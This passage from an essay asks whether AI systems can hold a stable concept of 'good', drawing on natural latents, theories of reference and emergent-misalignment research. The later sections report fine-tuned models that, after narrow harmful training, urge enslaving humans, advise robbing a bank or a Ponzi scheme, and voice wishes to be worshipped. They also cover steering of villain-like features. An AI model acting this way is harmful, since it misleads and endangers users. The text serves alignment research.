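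The result still holds approximately when its conditions are nearly met. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two majorities nearly always match, and the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

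This is the most encouraging result so far for a designer worried about ontology shifts. If a value concerns a natural latent, any later model that meets the conditions will contain that latent in some form, even if the designer has no idea what the model will be like. A natural latent would also be a good candidate for the kind of property that reference magnetism needs, and we could identify it statistically.

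Requiring the old and new models to agree on observables is awkward, though, because an AI usually changes its model to make better predictions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* points out that a theorem for approximate agreement would be much more powerful, since it would cover an Alice who is much smarter than Bob. Wentworth and Lorell don't require agreement about everything, so a designer can apply the theorem to parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly. For SOMEONE, those parts would be the lives of ordinary people with ordinary bodies. The theorem might then guarantee that the AI's new model still contains whatever SOMEONE referred to in those parts. It would not determine whether SOMEONE also refers to Ana's program, because the old model made no predictions about such programs.

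The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to do "the hard work" of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem therefore provides a list of candidates for what GOOD refers to, but choosing among them still requires an account of what fixes the word's reference.

### Whether GOOD is a natural latent

Researchers have hardly tried to answer this question. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins as examples, and very rarely discussing concepts like friendship or goodness. Its list of test concepts includes oranges, a dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness, but it leaves adjectives, which would include GOOD, for later. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten people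 work full time on natural abstractions.

We can at least apply the conditions to the two villages that disagree about washed-up timber. Let X₁ be what half of the northern villagers think about timber, and X₂ what the other half think. Suppose they all learned the same rule and each occasionally misapplies it, independently of the others. Then the northern rule is close to a natural latent, because we can work it out by asking either half, and once we know it, one half's mistakes don't help us predict the other's. The same is true of the southern rule among the southerners.

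Now let X₁ be everything the northerners approve of and X₂ everything the southerners approve of. Both villages approve of returning favours and helping relatives, so we could learn this from either one. We could not learn the northern timber rule from the southerners, so it fails redundancy and cannot be part of a natural latent over both villages. Only the part of morality on which the villages agree remains. Judging by the 60 societies that Curry and colleagues studied, that part may be quite large. An AI could reasonably hope to keep track of it through many changes of model, although it would not include an answer about the beam.

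Both of these latents are also facts about what people approve of. They explain what villagers say, which is why a model that predicts villagers would contain them. If goodness is something else, as Moore thought, none of this applies to it unless it affects what we observe. An AI could also have a perfect concept of what people call good and use it only to predict them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* warns about this, and says that a system meant to pursue human values must connect its own goals to the human concepts, not just track how people use them.

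Wentworth doubts that what people call good is what we should want an AI to pursue. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, a 2025 post, he argues that people's values are what they yearn for when they imagine it, while goodness is the messages people spread about what others should value. Children learn that it is good to share and not to steal, but also to obey their teachers and not pick their noses. If he is right, an AI that found a natural latent behind the word "good" might have found what these lessons teach.

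Wentworth's account of values also has problems. One commenter thinks it is important to help sick friends but feels only annoyance, not yearning, when delivering their groceries. Another asks about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals but learned from everyone that it is wrong. Wentworth's account seems to imply that the sadist's values favour torture and only goodness opposes it. Wentworth replies that the sadist may have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping friends, but that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do it. Many readers will take this as a reason to keep GOOD separate from what people yearn for, as Goddard keeps it separate from WANT.

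Even if every mind we examine has much the same concept of good, that might not show that the concept would survive a large change. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which came to look alike because both animals need to swim fast. This likeness depends on both having a spine, and squid, which don't have one, evolved a very different shape. Similarly, minds may share a concept because they learned from similar data under similar pressures, and not because the world supplies it. The post's main evidence comes from image classifiers, which label ordinary photographs of apples as people do but can label one a toaster after a change to the pixels that people barely notice. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, their mistakes became much more like human ones, so the match with human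 labels had depended partly on a detail of the classifiers' design.

An AI's concept of good could likewise match ours on familiar cases but differ when the AI searches hard for the best possible outcome. The post leaves open whether good is like this. A commenter who otherwise defends natural abstractions guesses that "good" as humans know it is not one. Another suggests that the concept comes from living in large groups whose members are mostly not close relatives. Humans would then share it across cultures, but intelligent insects with a very different society might not.

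In *Dialogue*, davidad argues the opposite, that there is a natural abstraction of good and that recent language models have learned it. The other participant thinks nobody has found one, and that our moral judgments fail badly outside familiar situations. They test their views on abortion, which davidad says has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and extreme weight once the fetus could survive independently. The other participant objects that most babies could not survive without their parents either, and doubts that a machine able to incubate a three-month-old fetus would change the moral question much. Davidad thinks it would. Both presumably agree that it is bad if someone dies, but they disagree about whether a new machine can change how much a fetus counts.

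## Whether language models have learned a usable concept of good

Davidad's claim that recent language models have learned an abstraction of good suggests a practical way around the problem. These models learned the word "good" from how people use it rather than from a definition. Children mostly learn it the same way, but from far less text. If a model can already tell kindness from cruelty, a designer could instruct it to do good things without defining GOOD. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) go further in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, suggesting that a model already grasps morality "in concept" and that, on some ethical views, the popular methods of aligning models are limited at best and may do harm.

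The practical reply works only if a model can predict when people will call something good, acts on those predictions, and is right about cases that people have not judged.

### Whether a model's word "good" refers to anything

A model that learned only from text has never seen anyone do anything kind. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this need not stop its words from referring. Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The marks don't refer to anyone. Now suppose that Luke, who knows of Peano only from reading that same sentence, sends it to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the result. Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model that learned from the same sentence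 may be in Luke's position. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community, but they deny that its lack of experience settles the question.

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's word "good" refers to whatever ours refers to. But a model could refer to goodness without knowing which acts are good. Luke refers to Peano although he cannot tell him from Gödel, and Putnam referred to elms although he could not recognise one. The model's word would also inherit any indeterminacy in ours, and perhaps add some. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, because its training text comes from many, and that this may leave its reference indeterminate. If BAD has a different extension in each of the two villages that disagree about the beam, and a model is trained on letters from both, there is no obvious reason for its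 word to have one extension rather than the other.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that models inherit reference. Kripke held that people who borrow a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has no such intentions, because it only calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Mandelkern and Linzen think the required intention can be minimal, since young children have it, and they leave open whether models have it.

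Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that the speaker's intention determines which comparison a word like "tall" makes. A five-year-old who is 130 cm tall is tall for his age but short for a human being. They therefore think the sentence "Malik is quite tall" is indeterminate when a model produces it, unless the user's question has already supplied the comparison. If Geach was right that "good" works like "big", a model's sentence "that was good" is indeterminate in the same way. Koch's 2025 defence of inherited reference may not extend to "good". According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026), the defence is meant to cover at least proper names and "paradigm terms", and it is far from clear that "good" is either.

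In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the vectors inside a language model, which are long lists of numbers, could be about anything except text. They give two conditions. First, the internal state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire, although the information may arrive indirectly through what people write. Second, a history of learning or selection must have given the state the *function* of carrying that information, so that it counts as an error when the state misrepresents the world. They think training on human feedback can supply such a history, because people rank a model's answers partly for truthfulness, and further training favours internal states that help to produce true answers.

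This is plausible for "uranium", because raters who check an answer about uranium can consult something besides their own opinions. But raters also rank answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, and training keeps whichever states help the model produce answers that raters prefer. The function of those states, if they have one, may only be to track what raters approve of. The model's concept would then be about approval, which is awkward for the account. Cojocariu's general objection to the account, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), is that a model's connection to the world is derived from human raters. This seems right for GOOD, and the raters' judgments are no better anchored than anyone else's. In a later blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states may represent something partly or wholly "alien", because the model may track features that matter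 for reward without dividing up the world as people do.

### Knowing what people call good

A designer may not care whether the model's words refer to anything, so long as the model can tell which things people call good. Some evidence suggests that models can. Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into a few kinds, such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity separates these kinds much as human labels do, and that this structure already appears in pretraining, before any training to behave well.

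A model can use this knowledge to imitate almost anybody. The 2025 review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes a 2023 experiment on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their moral justifications to the political identity mentioned in the prompt. We should expect this from a system that has learned how different groups use "good". The same knowledge would presumably let a model predict both villages' verdicts on the beam, but the designer would still have to decide whose verdict the model should act on.

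### Emergent misalignment

A model can also identify what people call bad and still do it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. Each example paired a request for computer code with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including calls to enslave humans. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

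Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that training on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance has the same effect. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Giving higher scores for wrong answers was enough to misalign o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, even though a score contains much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

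They looked for that representation with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. The search had three stages.

1. They compared the activity before and after the harmful training and picked out 1,000 features that had become more active.
2. They *steered* the original GPT-4o with each of these, which means that they added the feature to its activity artificially, and noted which features made it misbehave.
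3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect and checked that subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

The strongest feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the exercise on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers misaligned, while training on good advice in the same fields never made more than 0.5 per cent misaligned. Steering the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, with a single feature made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, while features picked at random had almost no effect. Because these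 experiments changed the features directly, they show that the features influence behaviour and do not merely accompany it. A search of a million web documents for text that activates the features found many stories about villains and domination.

Misalignment of this kind is easy to cause and easy to repair. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect health advice in training data, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the examples were wrong. Training on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each almost completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. That is too little code to teach a model ethics, so the model presumably still had its concept of good and had stopped acting on it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) supports this interpretation, since a model that recognises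 its own behaviour as bad must still have some idea of what bad behaviour is. The concept seems to survive harmful training, but a few thousand examples can determine whether the model acts on it.

### Whether a single direction separates good from bad

It is tempting to conclude that a model has one internal scale from bad to good, rather like the primes BAD and GOOD, and that training on any kind of bad behaviour pushes the model down the whole scale. Researchers can test this by calculating a *misalignment direction*. They record the model's internal activity during misaligned answers and during acceptable ones, average each set, and subtract:

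*v* = mean activity (misaligned answers) − mean activity (acceptable answers).

If there is only one scale, models that learned different kinds of bad behaviour should have similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports some support for a shared mechanism in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Haseeb and Tahir trained one copy on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. In each copy they ranked 368 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by how far each moved the original model in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads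 with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 51 to 13 per cent for finance, from 42 to 11 for sports and from 39 to 23 for medicine. These figures come from only nine prompts, and all three copies had learned to give bad advice, so the mechanism they share may be as much about advice as about badness.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility by changing the format of the training examples but keeping their content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. They also used examples of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these can cause emergent misalignment too. The table shows how similar the resulting directions were in two 32-billion-parameter models.

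| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

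Dangerous medical advice thus has more in common with a liking for bad music, such as recorder solos, than with the same advice in another format. A scale of moral badness would not behave like this, because bad taste in music is not immoral. The prime BAD might fit better, because it is not restricted to morality, but it would not explain the difference between formats, since rewriting something as code does not make it less bad.

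Li and colleagues also tried removing directions. The Olmo model that had learned bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. A designer who adjusted the same direction in every model to make it good would sometimes make it worse.

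This is strong evidence against a single control for good and bad behaviour, but weaker evidence against a single concept. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their directions may also capture differences in content and style between the sets of answers they compared. A model could have a general concept of bad that none of these comparisons isolates. Still, the steering experiments also suggest several kinds of badness. The villain feature in GPT-4o increased illegal recommendations but not false statements, whereas a feature for satire did increase false statements. In Gemma 2, Vetter and colleagues found one feature that made the model express a wish for the whole world to worship it and another that made it prescribe rules about gender.

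All these experiments use another language model to classify answers as misaligned or not. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human scores. That is good enough to detect advice to rob a bank, but we could not use this kind of judge to determine who should keep the beam.

### Moral judgments in different languages

If a model has one concept of good, its verdict on an act should not change when someone translates the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found that their moral judgments differed substantially between languages. The models generally matched human judgments best in English, even when the human judgments came from Chinese sources, which suggests that they weren't simply adopting the values of each language's speakers. Their reasoning varied much less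 than their judgments, and was mostly utilitarian in five of the six languages. The models seem more likely to have one morality, which they apply less reliably outside English, than a separate one for each language.

Some of the variation may come from how different languages use "yes" and "no". Suppose the question is "Didn't she do anything wrong?" An English speaker who thinks she did nothing wrong says "no". A Japanese speaker with the same opinion would normally say "yes", meaning "that's right, she didn't". A test that records only the first word counts them as disagreeing.

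Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, analyzed 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages to as many as 105 short moral stories. Two ways of reading a model's judgments from full sentences agreed closely, with a typical correlation of 0.94. When the question was negative, the opening "yes" or "no" agreed much less well with the rest of the same reply, with a correlation of 0.67. Studies that score only the opening word may therefore have overstated how much models' moral judgments change with language. Translating moral words carries a similar risk, as the difference between Chinese *bu daode* and English "immoral" shows.

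Huang and colleagues then subtracted the models' average verdict on each story in each language, leaving only what was distinctive about each model. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with about 5 expected by chance. So models seem to keep some distinctive moral leanings across languages. But when the models answered in free sentences, the number fell to 15, so the consistency depends a good deal on how researchers ask. A model can also be consistently wrong, and the subtraction removes any mistake that all eight models share.

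Shared internal features would be better evidence of a shared concept than matching answers. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found that up to half of the most informative features for a grammatical concept were the same in very different languages, and that altering the shared features had consistent effects. This makes shared features for good and bad more likely, but a model could use the same features for grammar across languages and still use different ones for morality.

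### Cases that people have not judged

Narrow training on harmful examples affects some situations more than others. Li and colleagues took 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each was from the harmful training examples. Prompts that were further away tended to get less misaligned answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that they could use activity from before the narrow training to predict which questions would get misaligned answers after it.

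Li and colleagues studied only harmful training. If the effect of good training also fades with distance, it will be weakest on unfamiliar questions, such as whether a technician may delete Ana's program. The repairs to GPT-4o hint at this. Correct health advice removed nearly all of the general misalignment, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than it was after training on secure code. Li and colleagues also found that when they added a few random fragments of text to the end of a question, the misaligned models' answers varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale of evilness, depending on the model. A model that reacts like this to meaningless text may also react to irrelevant details of a new case.

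Tests against human judgments cannot show whether a model is right about such cases, because two models could match every judgment in the tests and still disagree about deleting Ana's program. A designer could treat such disagreements as a warning, much as Armstrong suggests. Agreement would be less informative, because the models may have learned from much the same text.
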